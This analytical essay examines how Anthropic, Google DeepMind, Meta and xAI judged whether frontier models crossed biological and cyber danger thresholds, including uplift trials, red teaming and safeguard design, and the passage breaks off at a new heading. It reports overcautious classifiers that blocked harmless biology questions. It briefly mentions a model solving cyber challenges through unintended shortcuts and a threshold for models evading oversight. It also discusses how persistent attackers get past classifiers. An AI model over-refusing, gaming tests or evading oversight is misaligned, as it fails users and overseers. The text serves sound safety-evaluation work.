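Safeguards also prevent useful work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. This affected students and people trying to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some of that research looks dangerous to outsiders. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on the toxic components of snake venom.

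Anthropic imposed these restrictions on a model it had judged to be below CB-2. A supporter of this view would say this blocked medical work on a guess. Anthropic answers that a precise classifier takes time to build, and that without a crude one it would have had to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The restrictions therefore greatly hindered biologists but let everyone else use the model sooner.

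### Rules at Meta and xAI

Meta's February 2025 framework came close to making this view a rule. Meta would rate a model critical, the highest level, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and high, the next level, if it gave significant uplift toward such a scenario but not enough to carry it out. Meta promised to stop developing a critical model if it could not reduce the risk, and not to release one rated high. It could release a model that gave no significant uplift, with suitable safeguards.

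Both upper levels describe help that the model actually gives, so Meta had to find that help before either level applied. The word "uniquely" also excludes a model that only repeats what an attacker could learn elsewhere. Meta attached no test scores to the levels because it did not think the science of evaluation was good enough to supply definitive numbers. It relied on researchers inside and outside the company, whose judgments senior managers then reviewed. A model with worrying scores but no demonstrated uplift would probably have been placed in the lowest level.

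xAI, the company behind the Grok models, took a different route in its framework of August 2025. Its main rule on weapons concerned how often the finished model, with its safeguards on, answered forbidden questions. xAI considered a rate below one in twenty acceptable. The company could apply this rule without deciding whether the model was capable of helping an attacker, so missing evidence about capability neither held up a release nor permitted one. The weakness is that the same answer rate is much more serious in a model that knows how to make a weapon than in one that does not. Both documents date from 2025, and neither is a safe guide to what the two companies require now.

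### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

The most detailed example of this kind of reasoning comes from Anthropic, although the company does not describe its reasoning as a rule about the burden of proof. In September 2026, it had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold. The model had passed an alert line on both automated tests that Anthropic uses for this threshold.

Anthropic ran the tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. In the first test, the model received a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory experiment, but was not told what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it.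 The model made eight attempts, each with two hours of computing time.

Anthropic set two alert thresholds for this test. A model crosses the first if its average score beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its average score beats the best participant. Mythos 5.1 crossed the first in both design and prediction. In prediction it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its attempts beat every participant.

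In the second test, which used the altered viruses, the model had to estimate how likely each of 1,000 unpublished variants was to assemble into a working shell. It had no examples to learn from. Mythos 5.1 beat the specialist protein model and scored higher than any other model Anthropic tested under those conditions.

Dyno has never published the sequences used in these tests, so a model cannot have memorized the answers, and the first test has an unusually strong human comparison. But Anthropic had described success on each as a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the ability to design new biological sequences or predict how they will behave. A model could pass both and still be far from replacing a leading specialist over a whole project. Anthropic therefore turned to tests in which people worked with the model.

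The results of those tests were mixed. Experts thought most of the scenarios they developed with the model were largely feasible, and they praised its high-level planning and its reviews of the scientific literature, but none rated it as highly as a world-leading expert. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Anthropic also asked its own STEM fellows to attempt a harmful design. The model contributed a lot to the design, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

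Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2:

- It rarely had new ideas. It recombined published work well but tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.
- It had poor strategic judgment. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, reassured people about real obstacles until they challenged it, and missed the way errors add up over a long project.
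- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found. It almost never invented a citation, but a reader needed to know the field to notice the mistake.
- It was poorly calibrated on technical matters. It gave estimates without any indication of doubt and wrote plans that ignored limits it had been given, such as the available staff and laboratory space.

Better prompts and software reduced these problems somewhat, but the shortage of ideas and gaps in knowledge remained despite serious efforts to overcome them. Anthropic concluded that a well-funded team would still need the rare specialist.

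Anthropic has more than an absence of evidence, because in several exercises it found specific weaknesses that bear on the question. A developer that had to rule out danger could use the same findings. The dispute is over whether they outweigh the evidence on the other side, which was even stronger in June.

### The decisions in June and November

In June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as near the border of CB-2 and called its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also expected the model to speed up the work of well-funded expert teams on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

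The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Three teams had expertise in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Each team had Mythos 5 and 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

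CB-2 concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and the exercise tested almost exactly that. It is hard to think of a much more direct test that a company could lawfully run. Someone who thinks that danger must be shown could still find reasons to hold back. With three teams on each side, the specialists could have had a real advantage that, by chance, didn't show in the results. The task involved plants, and the graders judged written plans that nobody carried out. But a supporter of the view should also be able to say what result would have been enough, and Anthropic did not.

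A separate trial had less alarming results. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. In another trial, chemists with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, but there were just seven people in the first group and three in the second. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the threshold because it was weak at generating ideas and had poor strategic judgment.

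The company repeated the crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better because they spotted small technical problems, including one trade-off missing from the model's output. But the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The group that ran the exercise concluded that generalists using the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise on this task, and Anthropic agreed.

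Anthropic used the same exercise to reach different degrees of confidence. In September it no longer described the model as near the border, although Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than Mythos 5. The new result for the specialists and the biologists' ratings give some support for the change. The two additional weaknesses give less support, because Anthropic suspects they were worse in the earlier version of the model that the red teamers used. This reduced its confidence in the assessment.

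Anthropic used different exercises when it assessed Mythos 5.2 in November, so the results can't be compared with the estimates from June. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account of two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with the less capable Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

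This time a team of experts on such viruses submitted the highest-rated report, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited studies with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2.

| Model | Team exercise | Main weaknesses cited | Conclusion on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
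| Mythos 5 (June) | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Few new ideas, poor strategic judgment | Not crossed, but near the border |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the teams apart | The same two, plus misreading of the literature and poor technical calibration | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | An expert team scored highest, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Poor judgment of novelty and of which details matter | Not crossed |

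The reasoning is fairly consistent across the three decisions. Each time, the model did impressive work on a defined task, but Anthropic pointed to the model's ideas and judgment. The November result is the most useful for this view because it includes a low feasibility score that a later model could visibly exceed. Mowshowitz thought such a small improvement was unlikely to have put the model over the threshold, but he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect a more sudden change before it happened. OpenAI had used the same pattern of small improvements to justify caution with ChatGPT Agent.

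### A narrower definition of CB-2

Anthropic had also changed its CB-2 threshold before it assessed Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test changed from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the company's policy changes.

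The difference matters for Mythos 5. A model that materially improves an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon seems to help significantly, even if the team still needs its experts. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 would therefore have been a strong argument that the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, but a model could fit that description without crossing the threshold under the new wording.

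One argument for the new definition is that almost any good research tool helps experts, so a threshold for significant help might soon apply to every capable model. Another is that if a shortage of leading specialists prevents most groups from developing novel weapons, a company should pay special attention to a model that removes that shortage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. He also wrote that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" in responding to the evidence on Mythos 5.

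Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic changed the wording to clear a particular model, but the timing is awkward. The first model assessed as close to the threshold arrived soon after the change. People who want companies to wait for proof of danger have a particular reason to want stable definitions, because critics may never be able to prove danger if the developer can redefine what has to be proved while the evidence is coming in. Mowshowitz would allow companies to relax their rules when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar when a decision is pending.

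### One missing step is enough

CB-2 covers the whole process of developing and using a novel weapon, from design through testing to deployment. Testers need evidence about every part of that process for which a team would normally need a leading specialist to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they need to find only one part at which the model is too weak to argue that it has not. This asymmetry favors the conclusion that the model has not crossed the threshold, even when the testers are honest and competent.

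The effect can be large. Suppose the threshold requires six abilities and testers judge each one correctly 90% of the time. If a model has all six, the testers will recognize all of them only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In the other 47% of cases, they will report that at least one is missing, and the developer will wrongly place the model below the threshold. If a model lacks one ability, the developer will wrongly place it above the threshold only if the testers overlook that weakness and judge the other five abilities correctly, which happens about 6% of the time.

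In this example, testers who are equally accurate about every ability still miss a dangerous model about eight times as often as they wrongly flag one that falls short. Requiring more abilities makes the imbalance worse. The numbers are invented, however, and real mistakes would not be independent.

Concluding "not crossed" because a model lacks an ability is sound if that ability is required. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-5.2-Codex, but it had set an alert line for each required skill in advance. Anthropic cited two disqualifying weaknesses in June and four in September, but published no score at which any of them would stop disqualifying a model.

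Without such a list, people who examine a strong model closely will always find faults, as they would with human specialists. Experts also propose over-optimistic plans and misremember papers, and Anthropic reported no red teaming that put leading specialists' own plans through the same scrutiny. It is therefore hard to know how much the model's errors make it differ from the people it would have to replace.

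The weaknesses also differ in how much they would hinder the team that CB-2 describes. A well-funded group of competent biologists could catch some of the model's arithmetic mistakes and check its reading of the literature, but it would have more trouble if neither it nor the model had good ideas. Weak ideation is the most convincing of Anthropic's reasons, because it appeared in several kinds of exercise and persisted when people tried to get around it. The problems with calibration and the literature are less convincing on their own, since users can reduce them with better tools and careful checking.

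Mowshowitz questions whether strategic judgment is the right focus. An attacker might be held up by one technical problem or a gap in specific knowledge, and a model could supply what was missing without being able to manage the rest of the project. The model's weakness elsewhere would then keep it below CB-2 without protecting anyone. The objection applies more to the new definition than to the old one, which concerned the help a model could give.

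Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers may be falsely reassured by the belief that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, or skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. As a counterexample, they discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Although this case doesn't show that someone could do the same with a virus, it shows why a developer should have evidence that a supposed barrier would stop a determined person before relying on it.

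The most troubling example of the asymmetry is in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic listed two weaknesses in the model alongside its own inability to test whether the biological designs would work, which it treated as a limitation that made the other two worse. But the lack of testing is a gap in the testers' knowledge, and the designs might still work. If untested designs count as evidence for "not crossed", a developer could keep that conclusion because the decisive experiment would be too dangerous to run.

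A supporter of this view can accept most of these criticisms and still want positive evidence of danger. The remedy would be to publish, before testing, which abilities CB-2 requires and which results would demonstrate each one. Some critics would also add intermediate warning levels, so that a model could trigger a response before it had every ability on the list.

### Relying on a few experts

Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on expert red teaming. Only three of the experts were chemists, and they disagreed sharply, so replacing one of them could have completely changed the overall impression.

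Small panels can also miss evidence of danger. Suppose one in five qualified chemists would consider the model equal to a world-leading expert. A panel of three would include no such chemist about half the time, so the lack of a top score would be weak evidence that the model did not deserve one. This is a bigger problem for a rule that danger must be shown than for a rule that it must be ruled out, because under the first rule a small, inconclusive study leads to fewer safeguards.

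Anthropic relied on these experts because automated tests may not show how a model performs in the messier conditions of real research. The tests are short, and their designers choose tasks to bring out particular abilities. The tests may also miss improvements in general ability that make biologists more productive, so they can understate the danger as well as overstate it. For models as strong as Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considers automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision.

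The abilities in dispute are also hard to grade with software. Research ideas can't be checked against an answer key, and only someone who knows the subject can tell that a confidently written plan ignores an important obstacle. Anthropic further argues that getting the most scientific value from a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers who have used one extensively. Someone who has struggled with the model through a long project can describe these difficulties in detail that a score would leave out.

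All of this supports using experts, but it does not explain why there were only three chemists. A larger panel would have kept the advantages of human judgment while making the result less dependent on any one person. Outside reviewers who criticized the small number of experts still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, although they also wanted an independent assessment. Their position is reasonable. The repeated finding that the model lacked original ideas makes the conclusion likely, but the margin of error is larger than the wording "does not cross" suggests.

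### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but it still gave both models broader biology safeguards than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. A strict supporter of this view would not have added the broader safeguards.

Anthropic also set different defaults for its two thresholds. In June, it said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", because the model was strong and the company had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier models. It made no such presumption about CB-2. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had great difficulty showing that a model near a threshold was below it.

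Treating the thresholds differently is defensible. Several generations of models had already come close to CB-1, and Anthropic had the matching safeguards in place, so presuming that a new model was at least as capable added relatively little burden. CB-2 describes a much rarer ability, so a developer might reasonably want stronger evidence before announcing that its model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. But CB-2 also describes the greater harm, which is a reason to demand less evidence before acting.

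Anthropic avoided some of this conflict by separating the finding from the safeguards. It could say that a model had crossed a threshold only when the evidence was convincing, and still add safeguards when there was a serious possibility that it had. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to behave like this in general. He thinks they will treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it plainly poses the kind of risk the rule was meant to capture, even when it technically has not crossed. He also expects them to find a way around the rule when a model crosses the threshold but seems harmless.

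The official finding still matters when safeguards are voluntary, because outsiders cannot hold a company to safeguards that no finding required. Anthropic chose to add the extra biology classifiers to Fable 5, and two months later it narrowed them without having to show that the model's capabilities had changed. It probably had good reason, since many of the blocked questions were harmless.

The extra classifiers also offer no protection against someone who steals the model's weights and runs it without the classifiers. Anthropic kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5 and acknowledged that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example through such a theft. It did not think that such states were prioritizing an attempt.

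Safeguards can also fail to run. Mowshowitz describes an error, disclosed in the August Risk Report, that left contractors using Anthropic's models without the biology classifiers for almost a year. It affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, though this does not mean that any of them sought help with a weapon. A company that has announced safeguards still needs evidence that they are switched on and working before it can treat an uncertain finding about capability as unimportant.

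## The view that partial evidence should trigger partial safeguards

Under a rule that assigns the burden of proof, a developer either applies the threshold's safeguards or doesn't. Supporters of a graduated approach think this wastes information. Model H's score, just over the alert line, is some evidence of danger but well short of a finding. The company could add some protection now, then increase or reduce it when the trial ends. Before testing, it would decide which results lead to which safeguards.

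One argument for partial safeguards is that test scores are imprecise. Two equally capable models might score 0.79 and 0.82 by chance. If a single threshold falls between those scores, the developer would release the first model with ordinary safeguards but give the second the full set or delay it. With several levels of safeguards, the same difference would change a model's safeguards by only one level.

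Safeguards also take time to build, which is why Anthropic's early preparation mattered for Claude Opus 4. A lower level prompts a company to start that work while its models are still clearly below the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, uses this design. It begins with cheap preliminary tests and places "pre-hazard" thresholds below the "hazardous capability" ones.

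Finally, it is easier to decide honestly what an ambiguous score should mean before anyone knows which model will get it. Once a finished model has a launch date, everyone involved can see what they would lose with each answer.

### Google DeepMind's critical levels and alerts

Google DeepMind has built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around warnings that come before a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. In the first edition, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to have notice before one became dangerous. Google published the current edition, version 3.1, on April 17, 2026.

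Its main thresholds are critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also has critical levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

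The process has five steps:

1. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" for each critical level. It gives the model tools and extra computing power, because attackers may do the same. Google may skip this step for a small release to trusted testers if it would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached the level.
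2. Google compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level. This is broader than an alert line on one test, because Google may also draw on expert opinion and other information. The gap between the two should be wide enough that no model crosses it unnoticed before the next full assessment.
3. If a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and writes a response plan. Most plans center on safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.
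4. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can't release it until safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The company must support this with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and an internal body must approve it.
5. After release, Google monitors how people use the model and can reopen the assessment. It also checks later versions and repeats the full assessment if a version is much more capable.

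The third step matters most for this view, but it leaves most of the response open. Google sets the conditions for an alert in advance, but an alert commits the company only to investigate and write a plan, not to adopt any particular safeguard. Under the framework, a model that has not reached one of the company's thresholds is acceptable to release, so a model that has only set off an alert can be released with whatever protection the plan includes.

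### The tracked levels added in version 3.1

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, which sits below the critical ones. It marks the point at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google updated when it published version 3.1, that the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

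A tracked level describes a danger that already matters, whereas an alert is a forecast that a model may soon reach a critical level. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk and safeguards that make this risk acceptable, but Google requires the formal safety case only at the critical level. Tracked levels are the part of the framework closest to partial safeguards for partial danger, since they attach lighter duties to a lower threshold.

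Google has only two tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. When a model reaches the second level, Google periodically reassesses the risk and may add safeguards to its internal use of the model, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

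*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, called the tracked levels good practice but poorly defined. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the boundary between them, so a developer with an ambiguous result could choose either level. Google also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, even though its models have been triggering the cyber alert since 2025.

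### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on August 1, 2025, was the first model to trigger the weapons alert. It tests several hypotheses at once before it answers, and Google ran the full set of assessments because it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it scored higher than previous Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than earlier models' answers, and some were precise enough that a person might have been able to act on them.

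Google followed this up with in-depth expert red teaming, which found that the model gave real help at some stages of some routes to harm but left gaps. The company concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and that it needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. At the time, a model reached that level if it could give a poorly resourced person significant help that would substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

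Google released the model while the question was still open. Google DeepMind was then using version 2.0 of the framework, which already made safeguards central to most response plans. For Deep Think, these included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, several layers of monitoring for serious misuse, and limits or bans on abusive accounts. Google tested the safeguards against jailbreaks and wrote an internal safety case. The security of the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level, so Google did not need to change it.

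By November, further analysis had convinced Google that Deep Think was below the critical level. Google had protected the model up to three months before reaching that conclusion, which is the order this view recommends. But its response was hardly partial, since it included a safety case and security that met the critical level's standard. It looked much like Anthropic's precautionary treatment of Opus 4.

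### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after rewriting its critical levels to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model did not trigger the weapons alert under the revised rules. Yet its biology knowledge seems to have been at least as good as Deep Think's, since it did notably better on questions about planning DNA cloning and about the same on troubleshooting virology experiments.

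Google had evidence that this knowledge was not very useful to an attacker. Its experts found that the model's answers were accurate but rarely added to what was on the web, and lacked the detail that people with limited resources would need to follow them. Outside testers found that the model saved time for technically trained users, but that less trained users got little from it and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which beginners used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its description of the trial matches one that Hong and colleagues later published. An uplift trial that finishes too late for one model's release can therefore still inform the decision about the next.

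Even so, the alert stopped partly because Google had changed what it measured. If the safeguards had depended on the alert, they would have lapsed with that change. Google sensibly kept them as a precaution, though the alert system did not require it.

Gemini 3 Pro did set off the cyber alert. Google had based its cyber tests on more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. It asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers, then built challenges around the skills the attacks required. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, so some of the improvement may not come from the model itself.

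Google followed up with 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The result is reassuring about attacks that a model carries out alone, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model helps a skilled attacker, which is what the critical level concerns. A model that fails every full attack could still make several stages easier. The sample is also small. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar attacks, zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence.

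Google reached the same verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, quotes Google's statement. Google had tested the model further because its predecessor had reached the alert threshold. It found that the new model was more capable in cybersecurity and had also reached the alert threshold, but did not give enough help to reach the critical level. Google kept the safeguards in place. In the quoted statement, it does not say how much closer the improvement brought the model to the critical level.

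### The staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google also limited who could use Gemini 4 Argon. On September 30, it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were trusted cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google said the model had by then found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

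The restriction lasted two weeks. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons, but only against the critical level for cyberattacks. It also covers tests of how many kinds of dangerous request the safeguards catch and how well they resist jailbreaks.

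A staged release suits this view because it gives a company protection before it has determined what the model can do. Defenders get time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. But a two-week stage is much too short for most uplift trials, so it can't do much to fill the gap in evidence about biology. The next model may also arrive soon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced a stronger Google model only 15 days after Argon's public release. An alert meant to give notice before the next assessment has to allow for models arriving that quickly.

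### Levels tied to bottlenecks

A proposal from June 2026 would make the response to partial evidence more definite. It keeps high thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adds warning levels between them. Each warning level would cover a bottleneck, a step that normally stops or delays people trying to make a weapon. The developer would assess how much easier the model makes that step and for whom, without having to show that anyone could complete the whole project.

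The triggers would be things a company can lawfully measure, such as how long people take to complete a task with the model's help, or how much a human expert has to correct before the work is usable. The company would commit in advance to the margins that trigger each response, and might set separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. If a result exceeded a margin, the company would have to justify not adding safeguards. This partly addresses the asymmetry in CB-2, where one missing ability is enough to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold.

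Separate levels for knowledge and execution would reflect the gap between models' high biology scores and the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. With a single level, a developer has to average the two or ignore one. With two, the developer could block detailed answers on the most dangerous topics because of the knowledge scores, and wait for evidence about execution before restricting ordinary laboratory help.

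Counting how often an expert has to correct a model during a fixed task would also supply a number missing from Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5.1. If a company recorded this count, outsiders could see it fall from one model to the next.

A company can use time to completion as a trigger for safeguards only if it repeats the same exercise with similar participants and the same grading. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimates for Anthropic's team exercises imply that Mythos 5 made the work roughly 20 to 48 times faster in June, while Mythos 5.2 made different tasks about 7.5 times faster in November. Mythos 5 would have crossed a warning level set at ten times faster, but Mythos 5.2 would not have. Studies of weapons uplift currently differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with and how they score the results.

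Timing is another difficulty. If the best measurements come from uplift trials, the results will often be missing on release day, for the same reason as the rest of the human evidence. The June proposal leaves experts to define the levels, and they would need triggers that a company can check quickly. Exercises like Anthropic's, which take a team two working days, are more practical than an eight-week trial.

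### A set of levels for Model H

The company behind Model H might have written down something like the following before testing the model. The margins are invented and only illustrate the method.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Automated test below 0.80 | Ordinary safeguards |
| Automated test at 0.80 or above, with no human results | Classifiers for the most dangerous biology topics, account monitoring, and expert red teaming before general release |
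| People without training complete a difficult step at least twice as fast with the model, or need half as much expert correction | Full CB-1 safeguards, including checks on anyone who uses the model without classifiers |
| The company can't rule out CB-2 | No general release |

Model H's score of 0.82 puts it in the second row. The company can release the model next week if the classifiers and monitoring are working and a few days of red teaming reveal nothing that moves it up a row. In the meantime, the company could give vetted partners early access. The trial will finish about a month after the release. If beginners with the model do much better, the company adds the remaining safeguards. If a large enough trial finds little benefit, the company can remove some of its existing safeguards.

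Someone who thinks danger must be ruled out would object to that month, because if Model H really is over CB-1, the public will have used it for weeks with less than full protection. Those who think danger must be shown would object that the safeguards will block biologists' questions because of a margin of 0.02 on one test. The company can reduce both problems by choosing its safeguards carefully, but it can't eliminate them.

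### Partial protection and persistent attackers

Half the safeguards may provide much less than half the protection. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of attempts to get a dangerous answer. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. With a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts, the chance is 18%. The weaker classifier would stop careless people but do little against determined attackers, who are the main reason for weapons thresholds.

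Real attempts to get around safeguards are not independent, and a company that notices the first few can ban the account. This suggests that a lower level of safeguards should rely mainly on measures that keep working against someone who persists, such as monitoring, account bans and limits on who has access. A company could also save effort by covering fewer topics while protecting each fully. A classifier that covers every topic but is easy to get around is a poor choice at any level.

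A graduated approach doesn't work for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because the developer can't add safeguards later to other people's copies.

### Alerts that become permanent

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached Google's cyber alert. Each time, Google judged the model to be below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place. An alert that goes off for every model no longer helps identify which one deserves special attention, and staff may come to treat it as paperwork.

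A supporter can reply that the routine has been useful. It led Google to test more often and keep its safeguards running, and Google had a harder set of challenges ready when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the old ones. The better remedy for a worn-out alert is to add a new one above it and keep the safeguards attached to the original. Google's framework also allows the company to move the alert. This can be reasonable, since an alert set far below any real danger wastes effort, but Google also benefits from moving it. The company could publish each change with its reasons and apply it only to later models.

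Even with more levels, someone also still has to judge whether a model has reached the highest one. Google's critical level for weapons depends on expected harm, and Google describes its estimates of that harm as highly uncertain. The GovAI reviewer complained that version 3.1 does not identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Supporters answer that the judgment matters less if strong safeguards are already running by the time anyone has to make it. That is true for decisions about adding safeguards, but it helps much less in deciding whether to release the model at all.

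A developer may also have reason to prefer a permanent alert, since it can point to the alert as a sign of caution while avoiding the formal duties that come with the critical level. Google did resolve the question about Deep Think within a few months, but outsiders had no date by which to expect an answer.

The simplest fix is a deadline. The company behind Model H could promise to apply the full CB-1 safeguards unless the evidence has ruled out the danger within two weeks of the trial's end. An inconclusive trial would then lead to full safeguards. Alternatively, the company could let the extra safeguards lapse at the deadline unless someone has found a danger. Either rule settles who has the burden of proof. Using safeguard levels had only postponed that decision. Google says it takes the cautious approach by default. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels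 the model as having reached it and adds the matching safeguards.

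## The view that overall risk should be weighed against benefits and rivals

A deadline determines what happens to Model H when the evidence runs out, but the outcome still depends on whether the model is above CB-1. Some people think the company should first estimate how much harm the release is likely to do with its safeguards on, compare this with the good it would do, and consider what an attacker could already get from other companies' models. They would still consider the threshold, but only as one part of the estimate.

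One reason for this view is that it is often unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it also published a report on the harm the model might do through sabotage.

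Improving safeguards can also reduce risk more than a favorable trial result would. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Model H is over CB-1, and that its safeguards fail against 5% of serious attempts at misuse. The chance that the model is over CB-1 and its safeguards fail against a given attempt is 1.5% (0.30 × 0.05). If the trial goes well and lowers the chance that the model is over CB-1 to 15%, the risk halves. If engineers instead reduce the safeguards' failure rate to 1%, the risk falls by four-fifths, to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might reduce risk more by working on its classifiers than by waiting for the trial. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that whether people can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

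The most disputed reason is that one company's safeguards do little if its rivals have none. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses one of them to cause a catastrophe. If one company adds safeguards, most attackers switch to another model, and the chance falls only to 0.95%. If all five add them, it falls to 0.1%. Each company can truthfully make this argument, even though safeguards at all five would remove most of the risk.

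### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

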